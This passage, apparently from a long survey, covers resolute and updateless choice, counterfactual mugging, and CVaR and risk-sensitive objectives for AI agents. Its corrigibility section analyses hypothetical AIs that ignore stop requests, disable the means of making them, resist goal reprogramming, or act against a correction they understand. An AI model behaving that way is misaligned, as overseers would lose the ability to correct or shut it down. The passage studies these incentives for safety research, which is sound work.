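| Counter-preferential | A stored policy selects actions and overrides a step-wise evaluator that disagrees | The evaluator may gain influence over the actions |
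| Revision | The system rewrites its later values so that planned actions score highest | The rewrite may affect choices that the plan didn't cover |
| Constraint | Separate software blocks actions that depart from the plan | The system may find a way around the block |
| Second-order | The system adds a bonus for keeping to the plan to its step-wise score | A large enough gain from departing outweighs the bonus |
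| Fine-grained | The score of an action depends on the original tree | The system needs an accurate record of that tree |
| Conservative | The plan settles ties and choices between incomparable options | The system still departs from the plan when it prefers to |

A policy-level goal is closest to the fine-grained design, because its evaluation includes the original tree. The second-order design behaves similarly, but only if the bonus is the right size. In the urn case, the bonus would have to exceed about 0.65, and a better gamble would require a larger one. The counter-preferential design keeps a step-wise objective in the system, so the policy governs the system's behaviour only while the override works.

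### Can rationality require resoluteness?

Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that resolute agents escape exploitation, as long as they have an outcome worth aiming for. An agent with cyclic preferences may find no option in the cycle worth choosing, which leaves it with no plan to follow resolutely. But Rabinowicz denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time, not on how much control it has over later decisions. Self-control is a useful ability that varies between people, improves with training and tends to be stronger over short periods.

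Rabinowicz compares a person over time to a family with shared property. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader lets the wife swap x for y, the husband swap y for z, and the wife swap z for x, and charges a fee each time. The couple end up with x again, but with less money. Neither has cyclic preferences, and each swap was reasonable for the person who made it. Better coordination would have helped the family, but Rabinowicz doesn't think the lack of it makes either spouse irrational.

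Buchak uses a similar comparison to defend agents with rank-dependent preferences. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that these preferences can lead an agent to adopt a strategy when another available strategy is better in every state. In the example, the agent receives a bonus for accepting free information. In the urn case, suppose that looking at the ball before choosing a contract adds 0.005 to the utility of every outcome. The score of looking rises from 0.9901 to only 0.9951, so a sophisticated agent still declines to look and takes the sure million. Looking and then taking the million would have given it 1.005 rather than 1, whatever the ball's colour.

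Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when a better one in this sense is available. Buchak and Briggs disagree about whether looking and then taking the million is available to the sophisticated agent. Briggs says it is, because the agent could make each of the choices involved, even if it could not choose the whole strategy at any single time. Buchak replies that whether the strategy is available depends on what an agent is.

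On the time-slice view, an agent is a series of momentary selves that relate to each other much as different people do. The present self can influence later ones with incentives, but it can't choose for them. This makes sophisticated choice reasonable, but it also means no self can choose the whole strategy. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) likewise argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary actions, and uses this to rebut money-pump arguments. On the holistic view, the agent is a single thing that exists over time and can choose whole strategies, so it has no reason to treat its later choices as fixed. It should therefore choose resolutely, look at the ball and take the million.

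Buchak leaves open which of the two views is right, but argues that Briggs's criticism relies on part of each. The criticism works only if the agent must treat its later choices as outside its control and is also at fault for not controlling them. If two different people had made the choices, they would have missed a result that both preferred, but on the standard view neither would have been irrational. Buchak concedes that a theorist who accepts sophisticated choice and still considers the missed bonus irrational must reject her theory. Her defence allows risk-sensitive preferences to be rational on either view, though only the resolute agent gets the bonus.

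The philosopher Brian Weatherson holds that planning and doing must agree. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states a related principle: a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. A plan is choosable if the agent could rationally settle on it in advance, sure of following it. Schwarz calls a plan implementable if the agent could rationally do what it prescribes at each choice point.

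The sophisticated agent at the urn breaks this principle because taking the million is choosable but not implementable, while gambling is implementable but not choosable. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies the principle because it prefers to gamble both before and after the draw. A resolute agent can also satisfy it if the rational choice after a white ball depends on the whole tree. So we can't use the principle to decide whether to change the plan or the later choice. But if Gustafsson is right that acting against one's preferences is irrational, the principle counts against the counter-preferential approach, because the agent would be following a plan that it couldn't rationally implement.

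### What would trouble a designer

A designer who only wants a system to keep to its policy can set aside many of these objections. The designer can build such a system even if Velleman is right that a way of choosing can be useful without being rational, and even if Gustafsson is right that agents shouldn't care about sunk costs. The designer also doesn't need to settle whether rationality requires resoluteness or merely allows it. These objections would matter in practice only if the system could change how it makes decisions and found them convincing.

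Gustafsson's points about ability and cost matter more. A person who resolves to follow a plan may still be able to break it, and a designer has to find out whether a system will carry out the policy it adopts. The designer can often decide on a binding mechanism before the system faces any choices. Whether this counts as resolute choice or as a different decision problem makes no practical difference. But the mechanism may be expensive, and an adversary who can raise its cost or disable it can make the system exploitable again.

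Briggs also raises the practical problem that a risk-sensitive agent can't simplify a large decision by solving it piece by piece. An expected-utility maximiser can calculate the value of part of a plan once and reuse it elsewhere, but for a risk-sensitive agent that value depends on the rest of the plan. Buchak accepts this as a drawback of the theory.

The designer also has to decide whether the earlier ranking should prevail. Verbeek argues that the answer depends on the case. Someone considering an addictive drug should choose sophisticatedly and never start, because a plan to stop later would take more willpower than they are likely to have. In another example, which Verbeek borrows from Gauthier, a boy named Mark finds girls repulsive but expects to change his mind, as older boys have. He could keep to his present view by resolving to avoid girls or by enrolling in an all-male military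 school. Verbeek thinks he should do neither and let his preferences change, because his present view is ill-informed. If a designer fixes a system's policy while its ranking is similarly ill-informed, the system's resoluteness will preserve the mistake.

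## When should the policy be fixed, and what may change it later?

A policy-level goal ranks policies from one starting point, using the agent's probabilities at that point. In the urn example, 8.55 was an obvious starting point because the agent made its plan then and knew the odds. The designer of an AI system could choose the end of training, the start of each task or some other moment. Whichever moment the designer chooses, the system will later learn things that nobody had considered by then.

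### A request after the coin has landed

The starting point matters most for an agent that never made a plan. Vladimir Nesov described the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009). An honest predictor, which can work out what the agent would do in any situation, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would hand over the 100 dollars on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the toss and will never meet the predictor again.

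A resolute agent keeps the plans it has made, but it made none here, so resoluteness alone gives it no reason to pay. An updateless agent pays because it follows the plan it would have made before the toss, when a policy of paying had an expected gain of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars.

In this example, even an expected-utility maximiser changes its ranking. Before the toss it prefers a policy of paying on tails, but once the coin lands tails it prefers not to pay, because paying would only lose it 100 dollars. The proof that expected utility never causes reversals compares two policies that differ only after one piece of news, so their payoffs in all other cases cancel. Here the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, so the payoffs on heads don't cancel.

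The table shows when four updateless agents would pay, where X is the prize in dollars. The second agent's wealth is 1,000 dollars, and the third values money linearly.

| How the agent scores policies | Score of paying | Score of refusing | Pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected dollars | 0.5X − 50 | 0 | X is above 100 |
| Expected logarithm of wealth | 0.5 ln 900 + 0.5 ln(1,000 + X) | ln 1,000 | X is above about 111 |
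| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | −100 + 0.25(X + 100) | 0 | X is above 300 |
| Worst outcome | −100 | 0 | never |

If the prize is 200 dollars, the first two agents pay and the other two refuse, although all four judge the choice from before the toss. An agent's designer therefore has to choose a scoring rule as well as a starting point.

### From the independence axiom to updateless choice

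The theory of updateless choice grew partly out of doubts about the independence axiom. In June 2009, Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued that the axiom fails when people are uncertain about where or who they are. In one example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. To be sure that at least one of you gets a working vaccine, you should press C. You can't rank the vaccines by considering only your own room, because the better one for you is whichever your counterpart doesn't get. Nesov replied that independence can also fail for ordinary uncertainty, because what happens in one possible world can depend on what an agent would do in another.

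Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* two months later, on August 13 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The post describes what was later called updateless decision theory. Its agent has a list of programs that might describe its world, and preferences about how all of them run. When it makes an observation, it keeps every program on the list, even those the observation contradicts. It then works out how each possible response would affect every program, including those in which a predictor calculates what the agent would do after that observation.

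The agent can ignore any program that doesn't depend on its response, and the result is the same as ordinary updating. In one of Wei Dai's examples, the agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. Its best policy is to set the probability of red to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so its predictions change after every draw, just as they would if it updated by Bayes' rule.

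In this first version, the agent picks a response to one observation at a time. Wei Dai revised the theory in February 2010 so that the agent picks a complete rule for responding to all observations. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the revised version as a formula. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every rule f that maps inputs to outputs:

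EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The agent scores each rule f by its expected utility. For every way E in which the programs might run, it multiplies M(f, E), the probability of E if the agent uses f, by U(E), the utility of E, and then adds up the results. It finds the rule with the highest total and applies it to whatever input arrives. Since such a rule is a policy, this is a policy-level goal.

In the 2009 post, Wei Dai called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty "a temporary placeholder", and in 2026 he still considered the problem open. A designer could replace the expected-utility sum with rank-dependent utility and still have an updateless agent, like the third agent in the table.

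### Which beliefs should count?

An updateless agent always relies on its starting beliefs. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* adds a second predictor, No-mega, which gives 10,000 dollars to any agent that would have refused to pay the first one. Let p be the agent's starting probability of meeting No-mega instead of the first predictor. A policy of paying then has an expected gain of 4,950(1 − p) dollars, and a policy of refusing has one of 10,000p dollars, so an agent that maximises expected dollars should pay only if p is below about 0.33. Even after meeting the first predictor, the agent can't dismiss No-mega, because that would be updating.

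Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* illustrates the same problem by imagining a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing such requests everywhere else. An agent that started out thinking this world was likely might still refuse after years of evidence that it lives on Earth. Narrower starting beliefs would leave out the lizards, but an agent needs broad ones to learn about an unfamiliar world.

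A later starting point helps because the agent has by then ruled out many strange possibilities. But if the starting point comes after the toss, the agent won't pay the predictor. Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this trade-off between learning and keeping the advantages of committing early has no general solution. Soto extends the trade-off to mathematics by replacing the coin toss with whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. An agent that judges from before it has worked out the digit treats the question like a fair coin, while one that judges from afterwards refuses to pay if the answer went against it.

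A commenter replying to Soto proposes that agents should update on the results of computations but not on observations, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. These agents would miss out on some deals that depend on the digits of pi, but the commenter doubts that such deals are common. Soto objects that computations can't be sharply distinguished from observations, and that rivals might gain an advantage by not updating on computations either.

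Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, they learn like anyone else and react to what they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted, so they never need to stay ignorant. Soto agrees that they can learn. But they must decide from their starting beliefs which later actions should depend on which information, and those beliefs may be poor.

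### Possibilities nobody listed

An agent may also encounter a possibility that it hadn't thought of, and so had never given a probability. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or dare. Alice plays against an opponent who moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. If her policy is to dare whatever the opponent does, the opponent swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she gets −1.

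Suppose that, with probability p, the opponent is reckless and dares regardless of Alice's policy. Always daring has an expected utility of −10p, so Alice should choose it only if p is below 0.1. If she used rank-dependent utility with r(x) = x², p would have to be below about 0.05.

Alice hasn't thought of reckless opponents, so she adopts the policy of always daring. Then she sees her opponent dare and realizes that the opponent may be reckless. If she is "closed-minded", in Macé and colleagues' terms, she ignores this possibility and keeps to her policy, which may lead to a crash. If she is "open-minded", she asks what probability she should have given to a reckless opponent at the start. She then considers the policies consistent with what she has already done, and follows the one that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is above 0.1, she swerves.

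The same method protects the resolute agent at the urn from the trader's unexpected offer. But an opponent can exploit it in Chicken. If an ordinary predictor foresees that daring will make Alice think of reckless opponents, it can dare for that reason, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever an opponent might exploit the revision, but then she would dare even when she thinks a crash is too likely. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid both faults, and they prefer the method that is sometimes exploitable.

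Open-minded agents need a way to revise their probabilities when they think of a new possibility. One proposal keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed, but critics reply that thinking of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends standard Bayesian theory against the charge that it can handle new possibilities only with defective catch-all propositions, such as "something I haven't thought of". A catch-all would solve only part of a designer's problem, because an agent might give it a probability but couldn't plan a specific response to it.

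According to a reply under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, the original proposal for open-minded agents also let an agent revise its starting beliefs after reflecting on the principles it used to set them. This would help an agent that began with too much confidence in the lizards, but it also gives the agent more ways to justify abandoning its policy.

An agent that can rewrite itself might stop being open-minded, but Macé and colleagues think it would want to only if revising its policy took too much computation, might lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or made other agents treat it differently. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies more generally when agents maintain their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

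### Racing to commit first

If two drivers in Chicken can predict each other, each may try to commit to daring before the other does. Soto points out that even thinking about the other driver can be a disadvantage. A driver who concludes that the other will dare has a reason to swerve, and the other may exploit this. Both may therefore commit before thinking much, and if both commit to daring, they crash. Macé and colleagues worry that early advanced AI systems could make catastrophic commitments in this way, for example before considering what their rivals regard as fair.

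Several replies to Soto suggest ways to avoid such races, such as making early commitments unprofitable. Suppose both drivers have Alice's payoffs. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gets −0.5 on average. If one driver instead commits to daring, the other could dare slightly more than 5% of the time. The committed driver would then average less than −0.5, and would have done better to accept the coin toss. Soto answers that the committed driver may have a different idea of fairness and may commit to punishing this response. Another commenter points out that commitments help only against agents that can predict them better than chance, and that an agent can use random numbers to make itself hard to predict. Soto accepts that practical measures could greatly reduce the problem, but doubts that most superintelligent systems would avoid it easily.

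Races to commit can occur only if agents respond to their predictions of one another. In the urn example, no agent predicts another, so the resolute agent benefits from its policy without risking such a race. A designer can therefore build a system that keeps to its plans in ordinary sequences of choices without also having it commit early against rivals.

### Would the agent accept correction?

Developers may discover that they gave an AI system the wrong goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses "corrigibility" to mean a system's openness to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. An agent that keeps to its policy may accept or resist correction, depending on what the policy requires when people ask it to stop.

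Suppose two robots are each about to start a task that has an 80% chance of being wanted and a 20% chance of being harmful. People will ask a robot to stop if and only if its task is harmful. The first robot's goal is to finish the task, which it values at 1. The second robot's goal is to do what people want, so it values finishing a wanted task at 1 and finishing a harmful one at −5. Both value stopping at 0.

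| Robot's goal | Policy of ignoring requests | Policy of obeying requests |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 1 | 0.8 |
| Do what people want | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 | 0.8 |

The first robot treats a request to stop as interference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a similar agent that chooses both an action and whether to obey requests to stop. Ignoring the requests is never worse for this agent and is sometimes better. If its designers remove the option of ignoring requests, its best action is to disconnect the means of making them. An agent like this also has a reason to resist a change of goal. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, for example, a paperclip-making AI would resist being reprogrammed to make staples because this would lead to fewer paperclips.

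The second robot treats a request as evidence about its goal. Astral Codex Ten compares this to asking an AI to maximise whatever is written in a sealed envelope. If the AI guesses "paperclips" and people tell it the guess is wrong, it stops making paperclips. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, note that uncertainty about what people want gives a single agent a reason to defer to them.

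This reason doesn't always hold. Suppose people sometimes ask the robot to stop by mistake, and let h be the probability that the task is harmful once they have asked. Carrying on then scores 1 − 6h, so the robot ignores the request if h is below 1/6. A robot that has learned a lot about what people want may become this confident that the task is harmless. Keeping to its policy wouldn't prevent this, because the policy that scores best from the start already includes ignoring the request in such cases.

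Keeping to a policy can make a risk-sensitive agent either more or less open to correction. Suppose a white ball in the urn example represents a request to stop, and the agent gets the sure million if it stops and the gamble if it carries on. With r(p) = p², the resolute agent stops as planned, while an agent that reapplies its formula carries on. The earlier two-stage example with CVaR gives the opposite result. If reaching the second stage means that people have asked the agent to stop, and taking the sure 0 means stopping, the resolute agent carries on as planned, while the agent that reapplies its formula stops.

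Research on correction has mostly asked what kind of goal would make an agent accept correction, rather than when the agent should fix its policy. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. They suggest that an agent meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when doing so leaves it worse off. The robot whose only goal is to finish its task is a simple example. If its designers reward it for stopping, any reward below 1 gives it a reason to prevent requests to stop, and any reward above 1 gives it a reason to provoke them. It has these incentives whether it ranks single acts or whole policies.

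An updateless AI can also understand a correction and still act against it. Suppose an AI initially thinks the envelope is equally likely to say "paperclips" or "staples", and people then tell it that the answer is "staples". A predictor asks it to destroy 100 staples, and says that if the answer had been "paperclips", the predictor would have given 10,000 paperclips to an AI it expected to comply with this request. If the AI values each item equally when it is the one people want, its initial beliefs favor a policy of complying. An updateless AI follows that policy and destroys the staples, even though it knows that people want them.

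To prevent this, the designer could make the AI move its starting point forward whenever people correct its goal. But an agent whose starting point moves is no longer guaranteed to avoid a sure loss. In the urn example, a trader who could trigger or fake a correction just after a white ball is drawn could charge the agent once to remove the gamble and again to give it back.

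## How can a goal over policies be written down and computed?

After choosing a starting point, the designer has to write the ranking of policies as a formula and find the top-ranked one. Listing every policy is rarely practical, since a tree with twenty choice nodes and two options at each has 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. The standard shortcut is backward induction, also called dynamic programming, which solves the last choices first, replaces each with its value, and works back to the start. Whether this finds the best policy depends on what the goal scores.

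### Three classes of goal

Most of the ways of writing an objective that Subramani and colleagues compare fall into three broad classes.

| What the designer scores | Score of a policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Expected discounted sum of rewards | One point for each parcel delivered |
| Whole trajectories | Expected value of f(trajectory) | 1 if the total is at least three points, otherwise 0 |
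| The distribution over trajectories | F(distribution), which need not be an average | The average of the worst tenth of outcomes |

With rewards on single steps, an agent only needs to know its current state, but with a utility on whole trajectories it may also need to remember what happened earlier. Suppose a robot needs at least three points by the end of a task, and its last action is a choice between a guaranteed point and a 10% chance of three. It should take the guaranteed point if it already has two, but gamble if it has none, because one point wouldn't be enough. A reward that depends only on the last step can't produce both choices.

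A robot that remembers its points can make both choices, and it has no reason to change its plans. After any history, it ranks its options by the expected value of f over the complete trajectories that begin with that history. By the law of iterated expectations, these rankings agree with the one it made at the start. In the worst case the robot must remember everything that has happened, but a short summary is often enough.

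A goal that scores the whole distribution of returns can violate independence, and memory alone then doesn't prevent preference reversals. Suppose an agent's score is −(m − 5)², where m is its expected return. A policy that always returns 0 and one that always returns 10 both score −25, but choosing between them with a fair coin scores 0. The agent therefore ranks the mixture above both policies, which violates independence.

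A complicated formula doesn't always have this effect. Entropic risk, a common measure of caution, scores a return G as −(1/β) log E[e^(−βG)]. The logarithm doesn't change the order of the policies, so an agent that maximises this score ranks them exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with utility −e^(−βG) would.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) identify a condition that backward induction needs, which they call indifference to mixtures. If one set of continuations is at least as good as another from every state the agent might be in, it must be at least as good when the agent doesn't yet know which state it will be in. They prove that if a goal breaks this condition, there is some environment in which picking the best action at each state leads to a worse policy overall. The condition is slightly weaker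 than independence, since an agent that looks only at the worst outcome satisfies it but violates independence.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no way of writing objectives is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Ranking policies directly is the most general option, but it gives an algorithm no structure to exploit. CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of returns, violates the mixture condition but has a formula that makes it manageable.

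### Turning CVaR into a fixed utility

The formula, which dates from 2000, is

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/a }

Here X is the total return, b is a threshold, and max(b − X, 0) is the shortfall, or how far the return falls below the threshold. Raising b slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and increases the expected shortfall by that amount times the chance that X is below b. Raising b therefore increases the whole expression until this chance reaches a. At that point the outcomes below b are the worst share a, and b minus their average shortfall is their average return.

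The agent can maximise over b and over policies in either order. Moghimi and Ku search over b in the outer loop. For each fixed b, the agent then only has to minimise the expected shortfall of X below b, which is the same as maximising expected utility with utility function −max(b − X, 0).

This utility depends on the total return, so the agent must know how much it has already collected. State augmentation adds that information to the state. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the method for CVaR in 2011, and Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use a version in which the agent carries a budget, the amount it still needs to reach the threshold. Without discounting, the computation has four steps:

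1. Choose a grid of possible budgets.
2. At the end of the task, set the shortfall equal to the remaining budget, or to zero if the budget is negative.
3. Working backwards, find the action with the lowest expected shortfall for every state and budget, given that a reward of r reduces the budget by r.
4. At the start, pick the b with the highest value of b minus the expected shortfall divided by a.

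Wang and colleagues give an example in which an agent without this memory does worse. The agent first receives 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and reaches the same state either way. It then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble with a 75% chance of 1.5 and a 25% chance of nothing. Their figures correspond to a = 0.25, so the agent's goal concerns the worst quarter of its returns.

If the agent always takes the sure 0.5, its total is 0.5 half the time, so the worst quarter averages 0.5. If it always gambles, its total is 0 with probability 1/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, so the worst quarter again averages 0.5. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions, the worst quarter averages 0.375. The agent does better if it gambles after a 0 and takes the sure amount after a 1. Its total is then 0 with probability 1/8 and 1.5 otherwise, so the worst quarter averages 0.75.

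The table shows how the search over b finds this policy.

| Threshold b | Best action after 0 | Best action after 1 | Expected shortfall | b − shortfall/0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sure 0.5 | Either | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Gamble | Either | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Gamble | Sure 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Gamble | Gamble | 0.5625 | −0.25 |

With b = 1.5, an agent that has received nothing still needs 1.5, which only the gamble can provide. An agent that has received 1 needs just 0.5 more, which it can get for certain. An agent that reapplied CVaR at the choice would always take the sure 0.5, because the worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes is 0.

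Wang and colleagues show that for CVaR, the loss from using a grid is at most (1 + 1/a) times the grid spacing, so with a = 0.1 and a spacing of 0.01, it is at most 0.11. A more cautious goal, meaning a smaller a, also requires more data. When the agent learns from K recorded trajectories, Wang and colleagues' bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/(a√K). If a falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the agent needs 25 times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.

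State augmentation also works for goals other than CVaR. Pires and colleagues show that when the state includes a running total of the reward so far, dynamic programming can maximise the expected value of any function of the total return, provided the task has a finite horizon and no discounting. Earlier work found that without this running total, dynamic programming could handle only exponential utilities. Those work because e^(c + x) equals e^c times e^x, so the reward c already collected multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, whatever the future reward x, and can't change their order. Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to finish Pong with any score they requested within a range, which they selected by changing the starting value of the running total.

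Dynamic programming can fail on endless tasks, even if it starts from the correct values. Suppose an agent can collect one point now or wait, and its goal is to maximise the chance that its discounted return is above zero. Collecting after any finite delay guarantees a return above zero, so waiting one more step always ties for best. Pires and colleagues show that dynamic programming can then return a policy that waits forever.

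The utility −max(b − X, 0) arrives only at the end of the task, so a learning algorithm gets little feedback before then. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, instead reward each step by how much it reduces the shortfall. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one. The starting shortfall is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

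### One problem, one utility function

Once the search over b is finished, the agent maximises expected utility for the rest of the problem. In the earlier two-stage example with a = 0.1, the agent either gets 5 or chooses between 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of losing 2. One of the best thresholds is b = 5. At the second stage, taking 0 leaves a shortfall of 5, while gambling leaves an average shortfall of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4. The agent therefore plans to gamble, and because it keeps the same utility function, it still prefers to gamble when it reaches that stage.

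If the second stage is the whole problem, the best threshold is 0. The gamble has an average shortfall of 0.2 and the sure 0 has none, so the agent takes the sure 0. No single utility function over final amounts produces both choices. An agent that reapplies CVaR partway through the longer problem reverses its plan because it replaces the threshold of 5 with 0.

The agent at the urn with r(p) = p² also has a fixed utility function within each tree. The slope of the risk function at the probabilities that the chosen plan produces determines this utility function. The plan to take the sure million gives at least one million with probability 1 and five million with probability 0. The slope of p² is 2 at p = 1 and 0 at p = 0, so the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 2 and 2. An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities takes the million both before and after the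 draw. If the orange balls carry no prize, the agent plans to gamble, and both probabilities are 0.10. The slope there is 0.2, so the utilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and an expected-utility maximiser gambles.

This construction works because neither CVaR nor this rank-dependent formula ever gives a mixture of two prospects a higher score than the average of their separate scores. It is less informative for goals that favour mixtures. For the agent whose expected return should be 5, the slope at the best policy is zero, so the matching utility function is flat. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so we can't use the utility function to explain why the agent tosses a coin.

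An expected-utility maximiser could therefore do everything a resolute CVaR agent does in one known problem. The two behave differently only across problems, where the resolute agent's utility function changes with what was possible at the start. A designer can calculate b in advance and give the system only the resulting utility function and a running total. The system then keeps to its policy without needing a mechanism to override later preferences. But the utility function suits only the problem it was calculated for, and if the system recalculates b from its current position, the reversals return.

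Moghimi and Ku describe the same behaviour as a shifting attitude to risk. In one of their examples, part of the agent's goal is the average of the worst 40% of returns. The agent has a 60% chance of reaching a first state, where half of the possible outcomes belong to that worst 40%, and a 40% chance of reaching a second state, where a quarter do. It should therefore care about the worst 50% of outcomes in the first state and the worst 25% in the second. Weighted by the chance of reaching each state, these levels average to the original one: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%.

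They also tested agents that apply a risk measure once to the total return. In a simulated trading task, the worst half of the returns averaged 0.27 for an agent trained to maximize that average, compared with 0.14 for an agent that applied the same measure at every step. When the goal was to maximize the average of the worst fifth, the step-by-step agent did slightly better, averaging −0.17 compared with −0.21, but the gap was about the size of the variation between training runs.

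### Tracking the risk level instead

A threshold can take any value the total return can take, so the grid may be large. The dual decomposition instead tracks the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. It treats CVaR as the lowest average return an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities, if it can multiply none of them by more than 1/a. If the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the risk level in that state becomes aξ.

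In 2015, researchers used this idea to build an algorithm that was supposed to find the best policy for every starting risk level at once. Eight years later, others found problems in which it returned a policy that was not the best. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how the algorithm evaluates a policy. A policy's true CVaR is defined by letting an adversary choose the worst probabilities while the agent's actions stay fixed. In the algorithm, the adversary's choice determines the risk level, and the agent's later actions depend on that level, so they change when the adversary considers different probabilities. The adversary can therefore miss probabilities that would hurt the agent more if its actions stayed fixed, and the algorithm may overestimate the policy's CVaR.

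A better algorithm can't fully solve the problem. Godbout and Durand construct an environment where optimality requires conflicting actions for different starting risk levels. They prove that no single policy based on the state and the current risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

Muni and colleagues cover all risk levels in a single run, up to grid error, but they track a threshold instead of a risk level. The run finds the best action for every combination of state and threshold, and an agent with a given risk level a starts from the threshold that suits that level. The designer still chooses the risk level at the start, but can change it without retraining.

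### Goals without a convenient formula

Some goals have no equivalent of the search over b. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, considers agents that rank options by a version of rank-dependent utility that doesn't require known probabilities. Such an agent could compare all its plans at the start and keep to the best one, but Jaffray notes that this may be computationally intractable even in medium-sized problems.

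Jaffray's alternative uses expected values to generate candidate plans. It assigns a positive weight to every possible state of the world, and dynamic programming can then quickly find the plan with the highest weighted average gain. No other plan can dominate this one, because a dominating plan would have a higher weighted average. Repeating this with different weights produces a list of undominated plans. The agent then works backwards through the tree and uses its real ranking to choose among the candidates that remain at each node.

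This requires one run of dynamic programming for each set of weights, plus a limited number of comparisons. The final plan is undominated, but a plan that none of the weights produced might score higher by the agent's own standard.

Jaffray also asks how much each later self must give up. In the least demanding version, each self promises only that its actions will belong to at least one undominated plan, and it chooses sophisticatedly among those actions. This prevents money pumps and payments to avoid information. But in one of Jaffray's examples, the selves' choices still combine into a dominated plan, even though each choice belongs to some undominated plan. In the most demanding version, the selves accept whichever undominated plan the procedure selects. A compromise lets each self reject a plan that requires it to give up more than a fixed amount, but then the procedure may find no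 plan that every self accepts.

In the urn example, the least demanding version can leave the agent worse off. When the trader asks for a fee of 0.005 to leave the sure million alone, the agent can't pay, because refusing both offers dominates paying. After a white ball, it can still gamble, and it does. Judged from before the draw, it gets 0.9901, less than the 0.995 it would have got by paying. To keep the million without paying the fee, its later self would have to accept a loss of about 0.65 by its own scoring.

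### Discount functions other than exponential

If an agent with hyperbolic discounting keeps the discount weights it had at the start, its policy must take the time into account, because the best action in a state can depend on the date. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, combine such discounting with risk-sensitive goals. For tasks with a known final date, they prove that backward induction finds the best policy if the agent tracks its state, the time and a suitably scaled record of past rewards, and if the goal satisfies indifference to mixtures. Also searching over the starting value of that record extends the method to CVaR and related measures.

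They illustrate the effect on a grid where an agent moves towards one of six targets, each further away than the last. The table shows which target the agent should choose under entropic risk for different values of β. Where a target has two possible payoffs, they are equally likely.

| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Second target: 70 or 0 | First target: 40 or 0 |
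| Moderate (β = 0.5) | Third target: 40 or 10 | Fifth target: 70 or 20 |
| Strong (β = 1.5) | Fourth target: a sure 20 | Sixth target: 40 or 30 |

With hyperbolic instead of exponential discounting, the risk-neutral agent chooses a nearer target and the two cautious agents choose more distant ones. Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and slowly later, so they favour the nearest gamble over the next one but reduce the value of a safer, distant payoff less than exponential weights do.

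For tasks with no end, Moghimi and colleagues propose an approximation in which the agent follows its real preferences up to a chosen date, then switches to an ordinary policy that maximises expected exponentially discounted reward. They prove a bound on the loss from this approximation.

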